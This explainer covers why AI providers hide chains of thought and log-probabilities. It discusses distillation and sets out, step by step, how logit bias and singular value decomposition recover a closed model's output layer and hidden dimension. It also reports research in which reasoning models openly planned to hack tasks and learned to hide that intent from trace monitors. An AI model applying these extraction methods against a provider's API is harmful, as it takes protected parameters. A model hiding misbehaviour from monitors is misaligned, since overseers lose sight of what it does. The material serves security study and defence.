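# Hiding Chains of Thought and Log-Probabilities to Make Model Outputs Less Useful for Training Rivals

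## What can a rival learn from a model's outputs?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to large language models but keep the models on their own servers. A customer's software sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API) and receives text back. An API can also return the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, or the probabilities of the words it might have used. Developers now often show a summary instead of the full reasoning, and they limit or remove the probabilities. One reason is that a competitor can use these outputs to train its own model or to work out facts about how the original works internally. How much the restrictions achieve depends on what the outputs contain.

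### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. In English, it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use, which for recent models has tens of thousands of entries or more.

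The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In a vocabulary of n tokens, a token i with logit zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some interfaces return the log-probability (logprob), the natural logarithm of pᵢ, for the few most likely tokens. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives each log-probability as the token's logit minus a number that is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

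The logits come out of the model's last matrix, the output layer (also called the projection or unembedding matrix). The rest of the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the internal vector, whose length is the hidden dimension. The output layer has one row of parameters (numbers that training adjusts) for each token. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies that token's row by the internal vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) writes the whole model as softmax(W · g), where W is the output layer and g is the internal vector. The internal vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the first LLaMA models, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The methods for recovering parameters exploit this difference in length.

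For example, a toy model might have a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", it produces the internal vector (2, 1). The row for "Canberra" is (1.5, 1), so the logit for "Canberra" is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. The other three rows produce logits of 3, 1 and −2. The exponentials of the four logits add up to about 77.5, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities.

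| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.704 | −0.351 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.259 | −1.351 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.035 | −3.351 |
| banana | −2 | 0.002 | −6.351 |

Some interfaces also offer a logit bias, which adds a number the user chooses to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion* lists bias values from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, though support for such settings varies by model. Users ordinarily set a logit bias to steer the model's output. In an example from OpenAI, a bias of −100 on " time" stops a model from continuing "Once upon a" with that token.

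Logit bias can also reveal information about a token that the interface would otherwise leave out. Suppose the toy model's interface returns only the top two log-probabilities, which excludes "Melbourne". If a user adds 5 to the logit for "Melbourne", raising it from 1 to 6, the interface returns −0.170 for "Melbourne" and −2.170 for "Canberra". "Melbourne" is now 2 higher, so without the added 5 its logit is 3 below that of "Canberra", as in the table.

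### Training one model on another

Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that distillation means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. The first model is the teacher and the second the student. The term is older than chatbots and originally had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it for training a small network to match the probabilities of a large one. Most distillation is ordinary engineering, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. According to a think-tank report (CNAS, 2026), a developer copying a model can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the unwelcome kind "adversarial distillation" in its *Issue Brief* (2026).

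A student usually learns from a teacher's text through supervised fine-tuning. The student gets a prompt and the teacher's response, and at each position training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's next token more likely. Reinforcement learning instead uses the student's own attempts. The student tries a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. This requires no text from a teacher, but it does require problems with checkable answers and a student that sometimes gets them right. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a capable copier would use distillation first and then reinforcement learning.

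A model's interface can give a rival three kinds of training material: answers, reasoning traces and token probabilities. The answer is the text, code or other output that the customer asked for, and it may include the model's verdict on somebody else's answer. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the full text that a reasoning model writes while working towards the answer. The rival can use token probabilities as soft labels, which are training targets spread over many tokens, whereas ordinary text supplies only the token that the model chose.

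### One token, three views

In the Canberra example, a student with no initial knowledge would give each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25. Hinton and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, the gradient on each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the target probability. This gradient determines the direction and strength of the training adjustment to that logit.

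If the interface returns only the chosen token, "Canberra", the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. Training pushes the logit for "Canberra" up with a strength of 0.75 and the other three, including both "Sydney" and "banana", down with a strength of 0.25 each.

With all four log-probabilities, the pushes are quite different: 0.454 upwards for "Canberra", 0.009 upwards for "Sydney", 0.215 downwards for "Melbourne" and 0.248 downwards for "banana". From a single example, the student learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana". Hinton and colleagues make the same point about image recognition, where a network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, and far more rarely for a carrot. Such ratios carry information about how the network generalises.

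The top two log-probabilities provide an intermediate amount of information. They determine the targets for "Canberra" and "Sydney", but give only the combined probability of the other two tokens, 0.037. Splitting that evenly would give "banana" about ten times its real probability. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the remainder would cover 99,998 of them.

Very small probabilities have little influence on training even when the student has them, so Hinton and colleagues divided all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the toy model's probability for "banana" rises from 0.2% to 2.6%. Anyone with the full set of log-probabilities can do the same conversion, because log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant.

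A copier who sees only the chosen tokens can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. A thousand requests to the toy model would return "Canberra" about 704 times and "banana" perhaps twice. Those counts would give the probability of "Canberra" to within a percentage point or two, but almost no reliable information about the probability of "banana", and all thousand requests would cover only one position in one text. Whether a student gains enough from soft labels to justify that effort is an empirical question.

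### One problem, three views

A similar question applies to the reasoning trace, but it concerns whole passages. Suppose a user gives a model this problem: "A baker fills 13 boxes with 12 rolls each and has 4 rolls left over. She sells a quarter of all the rolls. How many remain?" An interface might return any of the following (the wording is invented).

| What the interface returns | Text available to the student |
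|---|---|
| Answer only | 120 |
| Summary plus answer | Counted all the rolls, including the loose ones, and took away the quarter that the baker sold. Answer: 120 |
| Full trace plus answer | 13 boxes of 12 is 13 × 12 = 156. A quarter of 156 is 39, which leaves 117. But the 4 loose rolls count too, so the total is 160. A quarter of 160 is 40, and 160 − 40 = 120. Check: three quarters of 160 is 120. Answer: 120 |

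Fine-tuning on the first row trains the student to give the number directly from the problem. The second row adds the order of the steps but none of the arithmetic. Only the third row contains the intermediate results, a mistake and its correction, and a check, and a student trained on many such texts learns to produce similar working. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly explains that the company guards its traces because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

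Real outputs are less tidy than the table. Javaheri and colleagues reproduce what two commercial models returned when asked in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas over a week. The final answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini contained the formula, 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 5040/24 = 210, and a second derivation. Its reasoning summary repeated both at greater length. The summary from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was two sentences and the same formula. Hiding the trace probably conceals very little on a problem this easy. It should conceal more on hard problems, where a model may try several approaches before one works and the answer includes only the last.

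Some providers also return the trace as an encrypted block that customers cannot read. The customer's software sends the block back with its next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

### Copying abilities and recovering parameters

A rival can use distillation to train a second model that does similar things. Hinton and colleagues describe the knowledge in a trained network as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which does not depend on any particular set of parameter values. The student model can therefore be smaller than its teacher, have a different design and share none of its parameter values.

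In parameter recovery, a copier sends queries to a model and uses the outputs to solve for entries in its matrices. This and training a model on another's outputs are both called "model stealing", but Carlini and colleagues distinguish them by goal. A copier seeking accuracy wants a model that performs as well as the target on some range of tasks, while one seeking fidelity wants a model that computes the same function on every input. They pursued fidelity and recovered the output layers of some production models, but none of the earlier layers.

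The output layer is a small share of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the total. A rival couldn't run a chatbot on this layer alone, because it only converts internal vectors into logits, and the rest of the model has to produce those vectors. But the layer does reveal the hidden dimension, which tends to increase with overall model size and which developers of closed models often keep secret.

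The two activities also use different outputs. Distillation can work from text alone, and the quality of that text matters a great deal. Recovering the output layer hardly depends on what the text means; Carlini and colleagues used random prompts. They needed logits, or an interface that let them reconstruct logits, such as one offering log-probabilities and a logit bias. Replacing a reasoning trace with a summary therefore does nothing to stop parameter recovery. Removing log-probabilities makes recovery harder and also deprives a distiller of soft labels, though the distiller can still train on the text.

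### Measuring what a restriction costs the copier

The natural measure of a restriction's effect is the query ratio, which is the number of queries a copier needs with the restriction divided by the number needed to get the same result without it. A ratio of 1 means the restriction doesn't change the number of queries needed.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimate how many calls it takes to obtain the probability of every token for one prompt, given a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary and an interface that offers a logit bias. If the interface returns the top five log-probabilities, each call can expose five tokens, so 20,000 calls are enough. A variant of this method that copes better with rounding errors takes 25,000. If the interface returns no log-probabilities, they estimate that an older method takes 800,000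 calls, which is 40 times as many as the first method and 32 times as many as the variant.

Carlini and colleagues count tokens separately from queries, because tokens usually determine the bill, while limits on how many queries a customer may send in a given period determine how long an attack takes. Packing more tokens into each query can make an attack both faster and more expensive. OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning tokens as output, so a copier pays for the whole trace but gets only part of its content.

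In distillation, hiding traces may weaken the student rather than increase the number of queries. The copier can send the same 10,000 questions, receive summaries instead of traces, and end up with a weaker student. Javaheri and colleagues say that defences are usually tested by training one student on protected outputs and another on unprotected outputs, then comparing their scores. To convert a drop in score into a query ratio, someone would have to keep adding summaries until the first student matched the second. If that took 30,000 questions in total, the ratio would be 3. If the first student never matched the second, there would be no finite ratio, and the loss in score would be the only measure.

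## What do developers withhold, and what reasons do they give?

Developers restricted reasoning traces and log-probabilities at different times. They have explained at some length why they hide traces, but have said very little about why newer models don't return log-probabilities.

### The move to hidden reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and hid the model's traces. Reasoning greatly improved results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematics students. o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems, compared with 1.8 for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published traces for several sample problems in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), but said that users would otherwise see only a model-written summary. It said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage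 and the option of monitoring the traces. It acknowledged that hiding them had disadvantages, and tried to make up for this by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

Some other developers at first let users read their models' reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose full traces were visible to users. DeepSeek also published the model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could run R1 and collect as many traces as they liked. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, also returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic withheld only some passages for safety reasons, which it sent to customers in encrypted form. Google let developers read the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. VentureBeat's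 *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* described this as one of the model's key advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Anthropic and Google both switched to showing summaries of their models' chains of thought in May 2025. Anthropic made the change with Claude 4, released on 22 May. That day, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out the new "summarized thinking" in the company's migration guide.

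Google's change came at about the time of its I/O conference that month and met with more protest, because developers had been using the raw reasoning to find faults in their prompts. In a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*, one developer called the summaries a "fundamental downgrade" in a post that collected 107 likes. A Google employee later explained in the thread that the company had removed raw reasoning from the API some months earlier, so API users had been getting no reasoning at all and the summaries were an addition for them. Google had left the raw reasoning in AI Studio because developers needed it, and the employee said that the company could explore bringing it back there. Another reply on Google's behalf conceded that the summaries lacked the depth that debugging required. Google also promised in the thread to give developers early notice of such changes in future.

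In 2026, Anthropic began leaving out even the summary unless the customer asked for it. This was the default for Claude Mythos Preview by April, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. By 25 November, it was the default for 14 of the 19 models listed in Anthropic's *Thinking*, and the other five were older. On several recent models, a customer who asks for the reasoning as part of the answer may get a refusal.

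OpenAI also changed its vocabulary, from "hidden chain of thought" in 2024 to "protected reasoning" by the autumn of 2026. The newer term appears in its account of an attempt to extract that reasoning, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The gpt-oss models are an exception to this secrecy, because OpenAI published their parameters and anyone running them can read the raw traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should treat those traces, and adds that the models on the company's own servers will not return theirs "for the time being".

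### What the interfaces return

The table describes providers' practices as of late November 2026, or the latest earlier date for which there is evidence. Entries marked "Unconfirmed" have not been checked against the provider's own current documentation.

| Provider | Reasoning trace | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Never in full; summary on request (June 2026) | Up to 20 tokens per position, on some models only (26 November 2026) | From −100 to 100, on some models only (26 November 2026) |
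| Anthropic | Never in full; summary on request, and by default on older models (25 November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |
| Google | Summary (May 2025); current position unconfirmed | Not through the OpenAI-compatible format (Gemini 2.0 Flash, undated); Google's own format unconfirmed | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |
| DeepSeek | In full for R1 (January 2025); current position unconfirmed | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |
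| xAI | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) | Unconfirmed (November 2026) |

OpenAI's limit of 20 tokens is up from the maximum of five given in its *Using logprobs* (2023). But some models don't return log-probabilities at all, and OpenAI warns in its API reference that support varies, particularly among newer reasoning models.

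User reports give some idea of which OpenAI models still return log-probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted a working request for 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, which isn't a reasoning model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, but other models in the GPT-5 series returned an error that reasoning models do not support them. EvoLink, which sells access to other companies' models, lists log-probabilities among the settings that GPT-6 Astra rejects, but this claim does not come from OpenAI.

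GPT-5.1 may be an exception because it can answer with its reasoning switched off. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also have this setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Whether GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna return log-probabilities with reasoning off is unconfirmed.

There is less evidence about Google, which accepts requests to Gemini in OpenAI's format as well as its own. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error after requesting log-probabilities in OpenAI's format and was told that Gemini did not support them there yet. The exchange doesn't show whether Gemini returns them in Google's own format.

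### What a summary leaves out

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary from the one the customer pays to use. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so a bad summary doesn't make the answer worse. Google's employee made the same point about Gemini, which still reasons with its full trace and produces the summary afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, some models have a concise summariser and others a detailed one, and a customer can ask for the most detailed version available.

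OpenAI and Anthropic don't give a typical ratio of summary length to trace length in these guides, but OpenAI's customers can work one out because each response includes a count of its reasoning tokens. OpenAI says a trace may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In one of its examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. A 200-token summary of that trace would be about a fifth of its length. For a 20,000-token trace, a 200-token summary would be 1% of the length and would have to leave out most of the dead ends and corrections.

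As with the fruit problem, a summary can reveal the whole method. One of Anthropic's examples asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives all three divisions, their remainders and the result. OpenAI's example asks for the capital of France. Its summary, which includes two sentences about keeping the answer short, is more than seventy words long, while the answer is six.

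The amount of detail also depends on the model. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more verbose than the rest, which Anthropic says is useful for refining prompts. Claude Mythos Preview instead summarises from the first token. Several later Claude models can also write progress updates between tool calls (requests to run other software, for example to edit a file). The model writes these updates for the person watching it work, but the customer receives only a summary of each one, normally a sentence or two.

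Customers who need the full trace have few ways to get it. When Anthropic launched Claude 4, it invited customers who wanted raw traces for prompt engineering to contact its sales team. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic still offers this, and according to its current guide, no display setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI may require organisations to verify their identity before using summaries with the latest models, but verification gives them access only to the summaries.

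### Reasons for hiding traces

OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave a safety argument for hiding the model's trace. A developer may be able to detect bad behaviour by reading a trace, for example if the model writes that it intends to manipulate the user, but only if the trace is legible and reflects what the model is really doing. Training the model to keep its trace polite and compliant with company policy would make the trace a less reliable guide, so OpenAI decided not to do this. But a trace without such training may contain things that the company would not allow in an answer, and OpenAI did not want to show these to users.

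Later OpenAI research on monitoring provides evidence for the step about training. The company's reasoning models often openly stated when they planned to subvert a task, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second language model could read the traces and flag the misbehaviour. When the researchers applied strong supervision directly to the traces, models could learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

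This supports leaving the trace untrained, but it doesn't show that users must never read it, since displaying a trace to a customer doesn't train the model. The connection is probably commercial. If customers saw offensive or alarming reasoning under a company's name, they would complain, and the company would be tempted to train the reasoning to look better. Hiding the trace removes that temptation. Anthropic used a narrower solution for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, encrypting the passages that raised safety concerns and showing the rest. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the filter misses something. OpenAI's published argument doesn't compare the two approaches.

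OpenAI's later *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says only that users see the reasoning in summarised form "for safety", without mentioning competition.

The commercial reason has become more explicit over time. In 2024 OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" without saying how a visible trace would help a competitor. The security firm Xint, which published a method for extracting OpenAI's traces in October 2026, said that OpenAI hid them partly to prevent distillation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reported that Xint considered raw reasoning much richer training data than final answers because it shows abandoned approaches and corrections. On 20 November 2026 OpenAI itself gave much the same account, calling traces "especially valuable training data for another model".

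In the same statement, OpenAI put most of its emphasis on the danger that a distilled model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. A copier could distil a model's skill at computer security, for instance, and then use the student in attacks that the original would have refused to assist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes a similar case and describes traces as a prime target. OpenAI believes that refusing harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because a student trained on thousands of harmless examples of ordinary programming and defensive security work may also become better at breaking into systems. To study this, OpenAI trained students from the same starting point, some on ordinary visible outputs and others on those outputs plus the exact traces, and compared what they learned.

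The safety concern and the commercial one lead to the same restriction, so outsiders can't tell from a company's conduct which mattered more. A company worried only about cyberattacks and biological weapons could hide traces on programming and biology and still show them for questions about tax or poetry. OpenAI and Anthropic hide them on every subject. Safety could still explain this, because sorting requests by subject is error-prone and general problem-solving habits may carry over from one field to another. But a company that wants to protect its investment would also hide traces on every subject.

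Anthropic's much shorter explanation, given in its documentation, is that summaries keep the full benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". It was already using that phrase for Claude 4 in 2025. It doesn't define misuse there, so the word could refer to training a rival model or to studying the reasoning for ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic has since accused Chinese developers of distilling its models, which makes the first reading plausible but doesn't confirm it.

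Google's employee gave a product reason, writing that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning and that a summary made for a better experience. Some developers on the forum suspected that Google was really worried about Chinese companies copying its work, but the employee didn't mention this.

Readability is a good reason to show most people a summary, but it doesn't explain why developers can't switch on the raw trace, which the employee agreed they had a legitimate use for. Anthropic's reason for omitting summaries by default is similarly limited. The answer starts arriving sooner because the server doesn't have to send the summary first, though customers still pay for all the reasoning. That explains the default, but the reason for not offering a setting that returns the full trace has to be "misuse", which Anthropic doesn't explain.

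### Reasons for withholding log-probabilities

OpenAI's reasoning models return an error message that log-probabilities aren't supported, with no reason given. The explanations come from users. One contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the absence back to o1-preview and left open whether it was a technical side effect or a deliberate choice. The same person, who was outside the company, speculated that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to produce the log-probabilities it returned, to conceal information about special tokens (markers that structure a conversation and are normally hidden from users), and that it dropped the feature rather than keep that calculation going.

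Most of the reasons for hiding reasoning traces don't apply to log-probabilities. Log-probabilities for the answer's tokens don't expose users to unfiltered reasoning, and the developer can monitor the trace whether or not customers see them. They also don't make responses harder to read, since the API returns them only on request. The concern about copying does apply, because rivals could use log-probabilities to distill the model or recover its output layer. If training on them makes a student model more capable, the concern about distilled models without safeguards applies too.

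In 2024, OpenAI restricted how log-probabilities work together with logit bias after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack. This is the best evidence that security has influenced the company's policy on log-probabilities, but it doesn't establish why reasoning models stopped returning them altogether. Another possible motive is that the probabilities in an answer could reveal something about the hidden trace. If the trace reached 120 by a clear calculation, the model would probably give "120" a probability close to 1 in its answer, but it might give a lower probability if the trace had gone back and forth between 117 and 120. OpenAI hasn't said whether this was a reason.

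Anthropic has also restricted the settings that control how its software picks each token. On 14 recent Claude models, the API fixes top_p at 0.99 and rejects any change to it or to the temperature. At that value, the software starts with the most likely token, adds the next most likely until their probabilities total at least 99%, and never picks the rest. In the Canberra example, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" together reach 99.8%, so "banana" would never appear, no matter how often a copier asked the question. Whatever its purpose, the restriction limits what a copier can learn about a model's probabilities by counting its answers.

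## How were output-layer parameters recovered from log-probabilities?

In early 2024, two research groups independently showed that log-probabilities reveal information about a closed model's output layer. Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two OpenAI models. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5-turbo and proposed identifying models by what their log-probabilities reveal about the output layer. Both groups worked with complete logit vectors, which contain the model's logit for every token in the vocabulary after a given prompt. Commercial APIs didn't return these vectors, so the researchers first had to reconstruct them using logit bias. The method is easiest to follow if we assume that the attacker already has the vectors.

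### Counting dimensions

Suppose the toy model from the Canberra example gains a fifth token, "Perth". Its output layer W now has five rows of two numbers each. Three prompts, A, B and C, produce the internal vectors (2, 1), (0, 2) and (4, 0), which W converts into the logits below.

| Token | Row of W (hidden) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
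| Sydney | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Melbourne | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Perth | (0.5, −1) | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| banana | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. In every row, column C equals twice column A minus column B, which would be unlikely if the five logits could vary freely. This happens because the internal vector for C is twice the vector for A minus the vector for B, and multiplying by W preserves such combinations. The internal vectors have only two entries, so any two that don't lie on the same line through the origin can be combined to make all the others. The toy model's logit vectors therefore all lie on a plane, even though each contains five numbers.

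The same holds for a real model. If its hidden dimension is h, all its logit vectors lie in a subspace with at most h dimensions. An attacker can find h by collecting logit vectors for random prompts until new ones stop adding new directions, then counting the directions. If n logit vectors form the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden internal vectors. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The rank of a product can't exceed that of either factor, so the rank of Q is at most h. It equals h if W and H both have rank h, which requires at least h prompts.

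A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the rank. It breaks Q into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the columns extend in that direction. The toy model's singular values are 10.26, 3.57 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the hidden dimension is 2.

With real models, rounding errors keep the last singular values slightly above zero. If the toy interface returned 6.01 instead of 6 for "Canberra" under prompt C, the third singular value would be about 0.003, still more than a thousand times smaller than the second. Carlini and colleagues therefore sort the singular values and look for the largest ratio between neighbours. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they found no such drop with fewer than 2,048 prompts. With more, the number of large singular values stayed at 2,048. For this count, the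 attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

### The unknown constant

A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. In the toy model, the constant is 4.36 for prompt A, 3.15 for B and 6.15 for C. Subtracting these constants means column C no longer equals twice column A minus column B. Every entry is off by 0.57, so the attacker would count three dimensions instead of two.

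Subtracting each column's average from its entries removes the constant and brings the count back to two. For prompt A, the logits (4, 3, 1, 0, −2) and the log-probabilities (−0.36, −1.36, −3.36, −4.36, −6.36) both become (2.8, 1.8, −0.2, −1.2, −3.2).

This recovers only the differences between the logits, not their original values. If OpenAI added the same list of numbers to every row of W, all the logits for a given prompt would shift by the same amount and the probabilities wouldn't change. Nobody could detect the change to W from log-probabilities, and it wouldn't affect the model's behaviour.

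### Recovering the layer itself

Together, columns A and B form a distorted copy of W. They equal W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix whose columns are the internal vectors for A and B. The attacker doesn't know this matrix. Carlini and colleagues get a more accurate copy from the singular value decomposition of all the columns, which gives W · G for some unknown h-by-h matrix G.

More queries won't reveal G. Suppose we double the first number in every row of W and halve the first number in every internal vector. The row for "Canberra" becomes (3, 1) and the vector for prompt A becomes (1, 1), but the logit is still 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. In general, multiplying W by any invertible matrix and the internal vectors by its inverse leaves every output the same. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker can't determine W exactly for the usual transformer designs, since the earlier layers can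 be adjusted to produce the altered vectors.

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, G would contain about 16.8 million unknown numbers, compared with 131 million entries in the output layer. Any choice of G preserves much of the layer's structure, including linear relationships between rows. In the toy model, for example, the row for "Canberra" always equals the row for "Sydney" minus half the row for "banana". The lengths of the rows and the angles between them change with G.

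Most language models have a normalisation layer just before the output layer, which rescales the internal vector to a standard length. Only rotations and reflections preserve length, so an attacker can in principle narrow the ambiguity further by ruling out all other transformations, which removes about half of the unknown numbers. Carlini and colleagues did this for Pythia-14M, a very small model, but the computing time grows with the sixth power of h. They also point out that many companies store each parameter in only 4 or 8 bits. Only one choice of G should then turn the recovered matrix into permitted values, but finding it is a very hard problem in general.

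### Results on open models and OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, where they could check the answers. For five of them, the recovered hidden dimension was right or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768 but appeared to have 757. At ordinary numerical precision, its internal vectors vary in only 757 directions. The other 11 appear at higher precision, with much smaller singular values. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which may be fewer than its designers gave it.

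To measure the accuracy of a recovered matrix, the researchers transformed it to match the real one as closely as possible and calculated the typical remaining error. This ranged from 0.00003 for Pythia 1.4B to 0.0006 for GPT-2 XL. A randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 0.02, more than thirty times the GPT-2 XL error. Storing the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in 8 or 4 bits didn't protect it, as the researchers found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

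They then applied the method, with OpenAI's permission, to five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | Recovered, typical error 0.0005 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | Recovered, typical error 0.0007 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | Not extracted |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Recovered but not published | Not extracted |
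| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Recovered but not published | Not extracted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5-turbo models. The researchers did not extract the output layers of the last three models, in order to protect the company's parameters. They write in one sentence of the paper that the layer extraction worked on all five models, but the notes to their results show that they only estimated its cost for these three. They deleted the data from the attack afterwards. Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs in response.

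The Ada and Babbage results are strong evidence because OpenAI could check them against the real parameters. The errors are similar to those for the GPT-2 models and roughly ten times those for Pythia and LLaMA. They are still small enough to leave little doubt that the researchers recovered the layers, up to the unknown transformation.

The singular values also showed which of the two common normalisation layers, LayerNorm or RMSNorm, a model used. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the internal vector's entries, which removes one dimension, but then adds a learned offset that hides the loss. Subtracting the average logit vector across all prompts cancels this offset, so the dimension count drops by one for LayerNorm and stays the same for RMSNorm. The test correctly identified the layer in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, and showed that Ada and Babbage used LayerNorm. The researchers couldn't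 try it on GPT-3.5-turbo because they had already deleted the data for that model.

### An outside estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues developed nearly the same method but were more interested in what customers could learn about the models they paid for. They call the subspace that contains a model's outputs its "image". On open Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024, the singular values dropped exactly at each model's hidden dimension.

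The result for GPT-3.5-turbo was less clear. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from version 0125 in February 2024, and the drop came somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit and guessed that the true number of dimensions was 4,096. Faulty outputs can only add dimensions, so about 500 of them would be enough to make 4,096 look like 4,600. OpenAI's API also sometimes returned different probabilities for identical requests, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on slightly different hardware.

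The upper limit is better supported than the guess. Finlayson and colleagues guessed 4,096 because developers traditionally use powers of two, but there are many exceptions, including Babbage-002, with a hidden dimension of 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models, with 5,120 and 6,656. Carlini and colleagues' confirmed number would show the true dimension, at least for the versions they tested, but it remains secret.

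Estimating the model's total size from its hidden dimension requires another guess. Most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought GPT-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. They said the total could be much higher if it were a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of parameters for each token.

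### Identifying models and detecting updates

Because different models have different output layers, the subspace also works as a signature. In the toy model, the logit for "Canberra" always equals the logit for "Sydney" minus half the logit for "banana". Logits of 4, 3.5 and −2 for these tokens can't have come from this model, because the logit for "Canberra" would have to be 3.5 + 1, or 4.5. A real model has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so its logits must satisfy thousands of such relations.

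Finlayson and colleagues tested this on an output from the version of Pythia-70M saved at step 120,000 of its training. They tried to reproduce the output as a combination of outputs from each of various Pythia models, including the versions saved just before and after that step, and measured what was left over. Only the version saved at step 120,000 gave a close match. The test doesn't require the prompt that produced the output.

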